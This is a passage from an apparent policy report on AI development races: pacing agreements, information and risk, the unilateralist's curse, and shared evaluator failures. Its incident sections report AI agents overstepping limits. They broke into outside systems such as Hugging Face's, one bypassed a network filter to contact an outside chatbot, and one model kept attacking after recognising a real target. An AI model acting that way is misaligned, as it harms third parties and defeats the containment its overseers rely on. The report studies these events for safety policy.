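and cheating is worth 1. A firm therefore keeps the agreement if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/N.

The threshold rises from 0.50 for two firms to 0.67 for three and 0.80 for five, because each member of a larger group has a smaller share to lose while the reward for cheating stays the same.

Ordinary impatience hardly threatens such an agreement. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, next quarter's profit has a weight above 0.99 relative to this quarter's, which is enough to sustain an agreement among more than a hundred firms. The weight falls if cheating takes years to discover, because the cheating firm profits for longer before the others respond. It also falls if the race may end soon. If there is a 30 percent chance each quarter that someone builds an AI that permanently settles the race, the weight drops to about 0.7, which is enough for three firms but not for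 four. The number of developers therefore matters most when they believe the race is close to ending.

Pacing also differs from price-fixing in how much a developer gains or loses by cheating. A developer that secretly speeds up has less to gain than a firm that secretly undercuts a fixed price, because it will rarely capture the whole market. It also has less to lose, since its rivals cannot wipe out its profits by racing in response.

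### A catastrophe that also hits the cheat

Price-fixers do not risk destroying their own industry when they cheat, but a developer that speeds up might. Suppose cheating carries a probability p of a catastrophe that ruins every firm before the cheat collects its gain. Cheating is then worth only 1 − p, and the condition becomes

δ ≥ 1 − 1/(N(1 − p)).

| Firms | Weight needed with no catastrophe | Weight needed if p is 20 percent |
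|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

If p is high enough, a firm has no reason to cheat even when it gives the future no weight at all. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, makes a similar argument about a single decision to build a superhuman AI or hold off. A prisoner's dilemma is a cooperation problem like the choice between testing and early release. In the essay's model, winning the race is worth W, losing it costs W, a catastrophe costs both sides D, and holding off together is worth 0. If the other side holds off, building alone is worth (1 − p)W − pD, which is negative once

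p > W/(W + D).

Above that value, the game is a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold off if the other does and to build if the other builds. The value is 50 percent if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, and 10 percent if it is nine times as bad. According to the essay, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, have both put the risk at 10 percent or more.

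The previous section's example of racing at an expected loss is also a stag hunt, because a developer would build AGI only if it feared that a rival would. The more rivals a developer has, the surer it must be that each will hold off. Suppose the payoffs are the same as in that example and every developer that builds has an equal chance of winning. A developer with one rival then does better by holding off if it is at least 60 percent sure that the rival will too. With two rivals acting independently, it must be at least 77 percent sure of each, and with four, at least 87 percent.

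One reader of the essay objected that the winner might gain more from victory than they would lose in a catastrophe, since they could shape the whole future or live far longer. The crossover would then be above 50 percent. The author replied that most government decision-makers do not think about life extension, though company heads might. The model also allows only one choice, to build or not, so it cannot describe developers that slow down for a while and speed up again.

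### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each change their speed of development at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk may grow with the firm's distance above the threshold. Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β.

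Firms pace by advancing together at speed g, exactly as fast as safety allows. Whether they can do so without outside enforcement depends on the effective hazard. If the firms race from the safety threshold instead, the risk of disaster may rise as they go. The effective hazard is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing worth the same as it is under the actual risk.

| Effective hazard | Strategies that can last |
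|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

The lower cutoff is the growth in profit that both firms give up by pacing together. If the hazard is below it, they lose more by waiting than from the hazard, so neither wants to wait. The upper cutoff is what a firm loses by progressing more slowly when its rival races regardless. If α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0.

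Between the cutoffs the firms are again in a stag hunt. Both would earn more if both paced, but neither gains by slowing down against a rival that always races. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, with an effective hazard of 0.9, a firm with a small lead would earn 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it slowed to the speed of safety until its rival caught up and then resumed racing. It would earn 0.3448 by racing at once, so it races, even though slowing would reduce its earnings by only 1.5 percent.

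Between the cutoffs, a threat can sustain pacing. Each firm announces that it will pace as long as the other does, and race forever once either firm races. The threat is credible because racing is the best response to a rival that races. Pacing is easier to sustain when safety progresses faster, the danger is greater or the firms are more patient.

If capability starts far above the safety threshold, the firms keep racing even where pacing would have lasted from a safer start. They would have to give up too much growth while waiting for safety to catch up, and their existing AI systems would stay dangerous in the meantime. An agreement is therefore easier to reach before the danger has grown large, although the firms may see less need for one then. The firms in the model care only about their own profits, so they may also race at a level of danger that the public would reject.

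The model has only two firms, so it cannot be used directly to study how the number of developers changes these results. A rough extension is to assume that each additional rival affects a firm's profit as much as the first. For a constant hazard, the lower cutoff then becomes (1 − g)(α − (N − 1)β), and the upper one stays the same. If α is 2, β is 0.4 and g is 0.5, the lower cutoff falls from 0.8 with two firms to 0.6 with three and 0.2 with five, while the upper cutoff remains 1.0. More rivals would make pacing together more attractive, because more of what each firm gains by racing comes at the others' expense. But racing would be just as stable as before, so a larger group could have more to gain from an agreement and still fail to reach one.

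The extension leaves out the practical difficulties of a larger group. When one of five developers breaks the agreement, the other four have to work out which one it was. They may disagree about whether to start a dangerous race over one violation or tolerate it. Some of them might keep to the slower pace together while others race, which cannot happen with two firms.

### Whether rivals should see each other's progress

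All these threats depend on developers noticing when a rival speeds up. Yet in a model by Armstrong and colleagues, information about capability makes a race more dangerous, and developers are safest when nobody knows any developer's capability, including their own. Real developers test their own models, so it is more useful to compare a race in which each developer knows only its own capability with one in which all capabilities are known to everyone. The table gives the probability of disaster in each case, calculated from their formulas with enmity set to 0.5. A larger μ means that capability matters more to winning the race and skipping precautions matters less.

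| μ | Developers | Each knows only its own capability | Everyone knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 2 | 3.0% | 9.7% |
| 5 | 5 | 1.3% | 22% |

Openness lowers the risk when μ, the range of developers' ability, is 1. It raises the risk when μ is 5, and does so much more with five developers than with two. Under secrecy, the danger comes from a low-ability developer winning, which is rare when ability varies widely. Under openness, the danger comes from the leader being only slightly ahead, which is more common with five developers than with two.

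In that model the developer with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. A parameter called decisiveness sets how strongly a lead in performance improves a state's odds of winning. Openness again has two effects, because states that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close take fewer precautions. With enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, public information is more dangerous only when decisiveness is above 6. At that level, dropping every precaution multiplies a state's odds of winning by about 400. Few real contests can be that sensitive, which favours openness, but the threshold of 6 applies only to this set of inputs, and the model has only two competitors.

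Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with Cold War cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production that his country did not have. The United States believed it was behind and built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 revealed a close race in space, and the United States sped up its own satellite programme. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases do not test it.

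Fudenberg and Koh also reach a result that favours openness in a second version of their model, where a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys its AI model after a fixed lag. A firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival reacts, and it keeps that lead. Pacing fails at any lag if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and can last at any lag if the hazard is above the upper cutoff. In between, pacing lasts only if the lag is short enough. With a constant hazard, α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, the longest lag that pacing can survive is about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6.

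These results conflict less than they seem to because they address different questions. Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues study how carefully competitors behave in a race they cannot stop. Each competitor chooses its safety level once, so nobody can punish cheating, and information matters only because it reveals who is ahead. Fudenberg and Koh study whether competitors can avoid the race, and information helps them see who has exceeded the agreed pace. An inspector could in principle confirm that a developer is keeping to that pace without telling its rivals how good its unreleased model is. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators embedded in the companies could shorten the lag, but these evaluators would probably also reveal something about who is ahead. That seems most risky when several developers are nearly level.

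### One developer slowing alone

If no agreement forms, a cautious developer can still slow down alone. Gan calculates how much this achieves when one of three racing developers uses a smaller share of its computing power for capability research and the other two choose their best response.

| Restrained developer's research share | Rivals' research share | Probability of catastrophe | Probability if all three had the restrained share |
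|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

Even the near-total halt in the last row achieves only 27 percent of the reduction that a common rule would. A drop from 75 to 57 percent would still be large if the assumed danger were real. Part of that drop occurs because the rivals slow down too.

When one developer slows down, its rivals may slow down too or speed up. Their chances of winning the prize improve, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. But as long as each rival's chance is below a half, speeding up by a month also raises that chance by more than before, which is a reason to speed up. Gan finds that when one of N developers slows down slightly, the others do the same only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times the business that each surviving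 developer keeps. That threshold is 0 for two developers, 3 for three and 8 for four. Gan sets the prize at three times the value of that business, so a slight slowdown would lead the other developer to slow down if there are two, leave the others' pace unchanged if there are three and lead them to speed up if there are four.

Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold, because every developer that signed it would gain by speeding up again. That conclusion depends on developers choosing a research share once and keeping it, so they cannot promise to slow down only while the others do. Such conditional promises sustain the slowdown in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Gan's result therefore applies best to a pledge that is unconditional or whose breach nobody would detect.

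A whole country can also slow down alone. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them. Following includes distillation (training on the outputs of American models) and copying methods that American developers have already shown to work. If American developers held back finished models for six months, Chinese developers would go six months without new American models to learn from, so ChinaTalk expects the gap in capability to remain. It expects limits on American computing power or research methods to erase a large part of the lead, but probably not all of it. If that is right, a six-month pause would not let Chinese developers catch up as quickly as the present lag suggests. The estimate depends on how much of their progress comes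 from following, which is hard to observe from outside.

### Proposals and pauses in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its unilateral pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the rewritten policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This resembles half of the pacing strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a leader can wait for its rival. The policy lacks the other half, a commitment to pace together when the firms are level. In the models, pressure on safety is greatest when the race is close.

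In July, employees of frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that had 1,386 signatures by mid-September. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI research, but does not yet ask anyone to slow down. John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. Such knowledge is valuable in a stag hunt, where each developer's choice depends on its confidence in the others, but employees cannot commit their companies.

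The first pauses followed safety incidents. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused some of the training for its latest models for two weeks and held its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the mood that August to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. But he pointed out that the developers had no formal agreement to slow down, and other companies kept releasing models. DeepSeek released one on 21 August, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek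 Unveils Test Model to Rival Anthropic's Opus 4.8* (2026).

On 12 September Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026): outside evaluators embedded in each company, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same and that Musk said Amodei was right. Fudenberg and Koh also list Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as a supporter. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's own delay of a model over safety concerns.

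Two days after the essay, the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) collected its experts' views on the new commitments. The commitment that OpenAI matched was about evaluators and did not limit how fast any developer could work. It may still help, because a developer that can check on its rivals has less to fear from slowing down.

OpenAI paused again later that month. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributed the pause to an agent that got around a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Google announced a new flagship model on 30 September, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026).

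The timing of these releases is weak evidence of how rivals respond to a pause. Google and DeepSeek must have done most of the work on their models before OpenAI stopped, and a decision to speed up or slow down training would show only in later models. The pauses were also short, partial responses to problems inside one company, so rivals had no reason to treat them as offers to slow down together.

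According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei announced Anthropic's next delay on 30 November, this time without a preceding incident. The company would postpone pretraining of its next flagship model, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow. Smaller-scale research continued, which Amodei expected to make up for some of the lost time. He also said that the company would extend the delay if its security had not improved enough by January. Six weeks is slightly less than the median time that a model spends at the top of Epoch AI's index, so the delay could make Anthropic miss one period in the lead but would hardly stop it from competing.

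Amodei now argued that only a law could ensure every company complied. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the five principles Amodei proposed for such a law: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent fully automated self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The last two go beyond anything the companies had agreed among themselves.

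Within hours, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human ability. UA.News describes this response as different from Anthropic's proposals and does not mention a matching delay in OpenAI's training. A developer could stay under a ceiling on ability while breaking a limit on the speed of development. The two companies therefore have the coordination problem of agreeing on which rule to follow, as well as the cooperation problem of keeping to it.

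On 3 December 2026, US officials met the companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies are to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by the end of January 2027. None of these deadlines limits how fast a company may train its next model.

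## Risks set by the least careful actor, and checks that improve with number

Developers depend on one another for safety even if they never agree on a pace, because a single company can harm them all through an accident or protect them all through a discovery. Whether additional developers make the group safer depends on how their separate efforts combine.

### Three ways that efforts combine

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared rules for combining individual contributions into a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they helped provide it. Under the usual rule, contributions add up. In a weakest-link task, the smallest contribution determines how much everyone benefits, as when a flood comes in over the lowest part of a sea wall. In a best-shot task, the largest contribution does, as when several teams look for a vaccine and the whole world uses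 the best one.

If effort varies at random, a larger group does worse on average at weakest-link tasks, where the lowest effort determines the result, and better at best-shot tasks, where the highest effort does. When each participant's effort is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the lowest of three efforts averages 0.25 and the highest 0.75. With ten participants, the averages are 0.09 and 0.91.

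However, people choose how much effort to make, and the rule affects that choice. Someone who neglects the lowest part of the wall gets flooded too, but someone who expects another team to find the vaccine can save the expense of looking. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) expected free riding, or benefiting from others' work without contributing, to be rarest in weakest-link tasks and most common in best-shot tasks. Their experiments, in which participants chose in sequence, strongly confirmed this. This is only partly reassuring for AI, because a developer in a race can gain by being the least careful.

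### Where AI safety tasks fit

Containing a dangerous model depends mostly on the least careful developer. If a model that can copy itself escapes from one developer, better security at the others will not bring it back. But outsiders can sometimes limit the damage. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which a model uploaded malicious code to a public software registry. The registry's security systems removed the code after about an hour, but 15 outside machines had already run it. Carelessness also matters only if the model is dangerous, so a careless company with a weak model may add less risk than a fairly careful company with the most capable one.

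Finding a safety technique that everyone can copy is a best-shot task. Once one developer publishes a reliable way to detect deception in a model, others can use it, even if nine other developers tried and failed to find one. The task is not best-shot if the technique works only with one company's training methods or if smaller developers cannot afford it, because safety then still depends on the companies that do not adopt it.

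Free riding can even make a discovery less likely as the number of developers grows. Suppose a technique is worth 1 to every developer, costs 0.2 to find, and is certain to be found by anyone who tries. Each of n developers decides without knowing what the others are doing, and holds back with probability q. Trying is worth 1 − 0.2, and waiting is worth 1 − qⁿ⁻¹, because a developer that waits gets the technique unless all the others wait too. In equilibrium the two are equal, so qⁿ⁻¹ = 0.2, and the probability that nobody tries is

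qⁿ = 0.2^(n/(n − 1)).

That is 4 percent for two developers, 9 percent for three and 13 percent for five. The problem would shrink if the discoverer also won customers or prestige, or if developers told each other what they were working on.

Success in spotting misuse can depend on the least watchful company, the most watchful one, or all of them together. A fraudster whom one company bans can move to a less watchful one, so the weakest effort matters. But a fraud that uses a model, a cloud account and a payment service leaves traces with three companies, and one alert company may be enough to expose it. If each company sees only a harmless-looking fragment, they need to combine their information. Cornes (2007) analyses intermediate cases, called "weaker-link" and "better-shot" tasks, in which every contribution counts but the lowest or highest ones, respectively, count for more. Much monitoring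 is probably of this kind. None of this applies to private use of a downloaded open-weight model, which no company can monitor.

### One failure among many developers

If each of n developers has an independent probability p of a serious containment failure in a year, the probability of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each developer's yearly risk p is 2 percent, the combined yearly risk is 1 − 0.98³ = 5.9 percent for three developers and 1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18.3 percent for ten. Over ten years, the combined risk is 45 percent for three developers and 87 percent for ten. For ten developers to be as safe as three, each would have to cut its yearly risk from 2 percent to 0.6 percent.

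Developers will differ in how careful they are. Suppose nine developers each have a yearly risk of 0.5 percent and a tenth has a risk of 10 percent, for a total of 14.0 percent. Halving the risk at all nine careful developers would lower the total to 12.0 percent, while halving it only at the tenth would lower the total to 9.2 percent. A common minimum standard can therefore reduce risk more than further improvement by developers that are already careful.

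The formula overstates the probability of a failure if the developers tend to fail for the same reason. In the extreme case, ten companies with an identical flaw would always fail together, so the yearly probability would stay at 2 percent, but each failure would involve all ten companies.

### The unilateralist's curse

An actor can endanger the rest without being careless. *The unilateralist's curse and the case for a principle of conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone, and all want only the common good. If each follows its own judgment, the group will act more often than it should, because the most optimistic member decides. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from the similar "winner's curse" in auctions, where the winning bidder may have paid too much, since everyone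 else thought the item was worth less.

Releasing an open-weight model fits this pattern well. Any developer with a sufficiently capable model can publish it, and nobody can recall the copies. Suppose five developers have similar models, and each estimates the net benefit of a release to the world. Their errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1. If the true benefit is −1, each developer has a 16 percent chance of wrongly estimating it as positive. The chance that at least one of the five does so is 1 − 0.84⁵, or 58 percent.

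Bostrom and his co-authors propose a "principle of conformity" that discourages acting alone, and discuss three ways to apply it. Members of a group can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. Each member can demand stronger evidence before acting, because its decision matters only when the others have held back. Or members can defer to the group, for example by accepting a majority vote. The table applies two of these approaches to the five developers.

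| Who decides | Chance of release if the true benefit is −1 | Chance of release if the true benefit is +1 |
|---|---|---|
| One developer alone | 16% | 84% |
| Any of five, if its estimate is above 0 | 58% | over 99.9% |
| Any of five, if its estimate is above 0.83 | 16% | 98% |
| A majority of five | 3% | 97% |

The stricter threshold blocks few good releases because each of the five developers has a chance to recognise one. This works only if their errors are independent. If all five relied on the same flawed evaluation, they would make the same mistake, and the stricter threshold would block 43 percent of good releases. Too much conformity can also block good releases. If each of the five could veto a release, a beneficial one would go ahead only 42 percent of the time.

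*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects to the principle on historical grounds, noting that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that past experience does not clearly support it. That is a fair objection to a general rule of conformity, but it has less force for a release that could cause irreversible harm on a large scale, since history contains few such cases. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017) suggests that people may already instinctively conform about as much as they should, in which case a deliberate rule would make them too cautious. This seems doubtful for AI developers, some of which regularly publish their models' weights while others refuse to.

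The remedies assume that everyone wants only the common good, which is a more serious difficulty in applying them to AI companies. A developer that gains customers or influence from a release may go ahead even if it estimates that the release would be bad for the world. Sharing evidence would not change its mind, and it would have little reason to accept a vote. The remedies also have to cover the first developer able to release a model with a given dangerous capability, because a second such model adds much less harm once the first is public.

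### Reviewers with the same blind spots

Independent errors are dangerous when any one developer can act alone, but they are useful when several reviewers check for the same faults. Checking is a best-shot task because a fault gets through only if every reviewer misses it. If three reviewers each independently miss 20 percent of faults, all three will miss the same fault with probability 0.2³ = 0.008, or 0.8 percent.

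Reviewers who use the same methods or tools will often miss the same faults, however. A fault in something they share that defeats several safeguards together is a common-cause failure. Reliability engineers have a simple formula for it, the beta-factor model. If q is each reviewer's miss rate, β is the share of those misses that comes from a common cause, and n is the number of reviewers, then the proportion of faults that all of them miss is approximately

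βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ.

If each reviewer misses 20 percent of problems (q) and 30 percent of those misses are common to all reviewers (β), three reviewers together miss 0.06 + 0.14³ = 6.3 percent of problems, almost eight times the 0.8 percent that three independent reviewers would miss.

| Reviewers | Faults missed if all misses are independent | Faults missed if 30 percent of misses share a cause |
|---|---|---|
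| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 8.0% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 6.0% |

Adding more reviewers of the same kind cannot bring the last column below 6 percent. Reducing the causes of misses that reviewers share works better. If only 10 percent of misses shared a cause, three reviewers would together miss 2.6 percent of faults. Three worse reviewers, who each missed 30 percent of faults but for unrelated reasons, would together miss 2.7 percent.

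Even imperfect checks can outweigh the effect of having more developers. Suppose three reviewers examine each of the ten developers above for the faults that cause containment failures. Together they miss 6.3 percent of the faults, and the developers fix the rest. The yearly probability of a failure falls from 18.3 to about 1.2 percent, well below the 5.9 percent for three developers without reviewers. This result assumes that companies act on what the reviewers find and that the review itself is safe.

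### One outside evaluator and four developers

In 2026, tests by the Israeli security company Irregular showed that this last assumption can fail. Irregular tests models' hacking skills for several developers before release. In some tests, models that were supposed to attack simulated targets had internet access and broke into real systems. Four developers have confirmed that this happened with their models.

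| Developer | Date of its public statement | Outside parties affected | How the developer found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | Three organisations | Reviewed its own test records |
| OpenAI | 4 August | One website | Irregular told it on 29 July |
| Meta | 5 August | One service | Irregular told it |
| Google | 18 September | Three companies | Irregular told it in late July |

OpenAI (2026) reported that Irregular had also told it about related incidents at other developers "from the same testing environment". Griffin and Metz reported in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that Meta's spokesperson blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, confirmed the incidents at Google. Irregular then confirmed that they involved the same security issues as the others, according to Sabin (2026)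 in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*.

The accounts differ slightly on what the developers' incidents had in common. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes its customers' disclosures to "the same underlying issue" in a single test scenario, where the name of an invented company happened to match a real web domain. Anthropic counts three incidents in three different scenarios. All three involved unintended internet access, but the matching name explains only one. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, and neither company knew that this was wrong.

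The developers' arrangements with Irregular may also have shared a weakness. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards, which left them with different expectations. In November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames 'Error'*. Irregular says it usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation.

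Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that the similar break-ins four rivals reported within two months were largely one problem at one supplier, not four separate signs that developers were losing control of their models. The arithmetic supports this. One mistake at a shared supplier was enough to cause all four incidents, whereas if each developer had an independent 2 percent chance of such an incident in a given year, all four would have one in the same year about once in six million years.

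The models' behaviour still varied after they reached real systems. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that the target was real, while a newer research model stopped. Google says its model stopped in all three cases. The common cause exposed every developer to the same hazard, but the amount of harm also depended on each company's model.

Having several customers probably helped Irregular find the problem. The earliest incidents happened in April, and nobody noticed them for about three months. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. It found six problem runs among 141,006 and notified Irregular on 27 July. Irregular reviewed its own logs after working with one customer on the issue, and told OpenAI on 29 July. One developer's search seems to have been enough to warn the others, as in a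 best-shot task. An Irregular customer that had heard nothing from its rivals might have had no reason to look.

Four affected developers have been confirmed, and there could be more. In August, Irregular declined to say whether the fault had affected other clients (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Only three developers had come forward by then, and Google became the fourth six weeks later. Bloomberg still named the same four in November.

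Several other incidents in 2026 had different causes. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) links Irregular to the Hugging Face breach, but OpenAI describes that breach as separate. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions online in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given them internet access. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October involving another company, Trajectory Labs.

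Replacing Irregular would not remove every common cause. Bloomberg notes that Lahav and the AI Security Institute think realistic tests of hacking skill may need controlled internet access. If most evaluators share that view, developers that use different evaluators will still run powerful models in environments connected to the internet. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* recommends that evaluators keep a record of each test's set-up, so that every customer can check whether a fault discovered later affected its own runs. Such records would not prevent a shared fault, but they could help people notice it sooner.

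Using more evaluators also creates risk, because each must contain the models it tests. Suppose each evaluator independently has a 5 percent chance each year of making a mistake that exposes all its customers. If four developers share one evaluator, there is a 5 percent chance of an incident that involves all four. If each has its own evaluator, the chance of at least one incident rises to 18.5 percent, but the chance that all four developers have one falls to about 1 in 160,000. A developer that hired all four evaluators to catch more faults in its model would raise its own chance of an incident from 5 to 18.5 percent.

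## How responsibility and monitoring divide between developers and deployers

In Irregular's tests, a misunderstanding between two companies was enough to expose outsiders to attack. A model on the market usually involves more than two companies, passing from its developer through one or more intermediaries to a deployer. Each company has part of the information about a danger and part of the power to stop it.

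### Blame after a harm and effort before it

Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described the "problem of many hands" in government. Many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, so it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. The usual answers are to blame whoever is in charge or the whole group. Thompson thinks both distort the idea of responsibility, and prefers to judge each person by whether they helped cause the outcome and acted willingly.

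The invented logistics firm whose agent broke into a parts supplier's server shows why responsibility is hard to divide. The developer trained a model that could hack, but did not choose its task. The cloud company carried the traffic without knowing its purpose. The logistics firm chose the task, but never told the agent to break in. All three helped cause the harm, and each can claim ignorance of some part of it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, a 2022 paper on machine learning, adds in its account of "many hands" that the number of contributors has no clear limit once a system uses other companies' models or software tools.

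*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom 1982) analyses the problem that people who share a result each put in too little effort. In Border's version (2004), also titled *Moral hazard in teams*, team members see only their total output and not one another's effort. Suppose three companies in a chain face an expected harm of 90, and each can take a precaution that costs 10 and removes 24 of the harm. A court sees only the harm and splits the damages equally. A company that spends 10 on the precaution then saves only 8 in damages, so none takes it, although all three together would remove 72 of the harm for 30.

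Holmstrom's solution needs an outsider to run an incentive scheme that does not balance the budget. If each company had to pay the full damages, taking precautions would save it 24, and all three would take them. Together they would pay three times the harm, so someone outside the chain, such as a public fund, would have to receive the surplus.

Either problem can occur without the other. A contract may state exactly how three companies split the damages, so that it is clear who must answer for a harm, but still leave each company with too little reason to prevent it. Or all three may work hard to prevent harm and still cause it through an interaction that none of them foresaw. Better incentives would do little in that case, because the companies lacked information.

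### What each company can see and stop

| | Can see | Usually cannot see | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, test results and traffic on its own service | Traffic on other companies' servers, and what customers do with the answers | Harmful behaviour, by retraining the model, and accounts on its own service |
| Intermediary | Accounts, payments and traffic, including content where its contracts allow | How the developer trained the model, and why a customer sends a request | An account, or all access through its servers |
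| Deployer | Its own purpose, its users, the connected tools and the consequences | Training, faults the developer has not disclosed, and misuse by other customers | Its own product, an agent's permissions, and its use of a given model |

The split between developers and deployers is sharper for general-purpose models than for older AI. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) points out that the developer of a single-task model knows its final use and often works with the customer, while the developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee many of its uses. Other companies now adapt or integrate models, which makes the roles harder to tell apart.

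A model's instructions may come from several companies. Each can add a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that accompanies the user's request. *Position is Power* (2025) notes that deployers and users often do not know what others have added. A deployer investigating strange behaviour may therefore not have access to the text that caused it.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the company using an AI system may not know its risks. Suppliers keep what they know to themselves, most likely for commercial confidentiality. They may not realise they have created a risk. Or the risk may come from the way several suppliers' technologies interact, and appear only in use. A duty to disclose would help when suppliers withhold what they know, but they cannot disclose risks they have not found. To find risks that come from interactions, someone has to test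 the assembled system.

Research on AI supply chains suggests that companies share information poorly even when they aren't deliberately keeping secrets. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) finds that companies often build on one another's work with little documentation of what lies upstream or downstream. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses Cobbe and colleagues' term "accountability horizon" for a company's limited view beyond its direct contractual partners. In a case study in *AI Supply Chains* (2025), a company must explain its system's predictions but cannot probe the models it buys, so it has to build its explanation on those of its suppliers. The resulting explanation can become less reliable as the chain grows.

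Some intermediaries also hide their suppliers on purpose. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* reports that Google investigated an underground service that claimed to run its own private model and found that the service relied on several companies' products, including Google's Gemini. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic claims that the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded their customers' requests to Anthropic's models. If this is true, those customers did not know which company was processing their data, and Anthropic could not tell whose requests it was answering.

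### One operation, several providers

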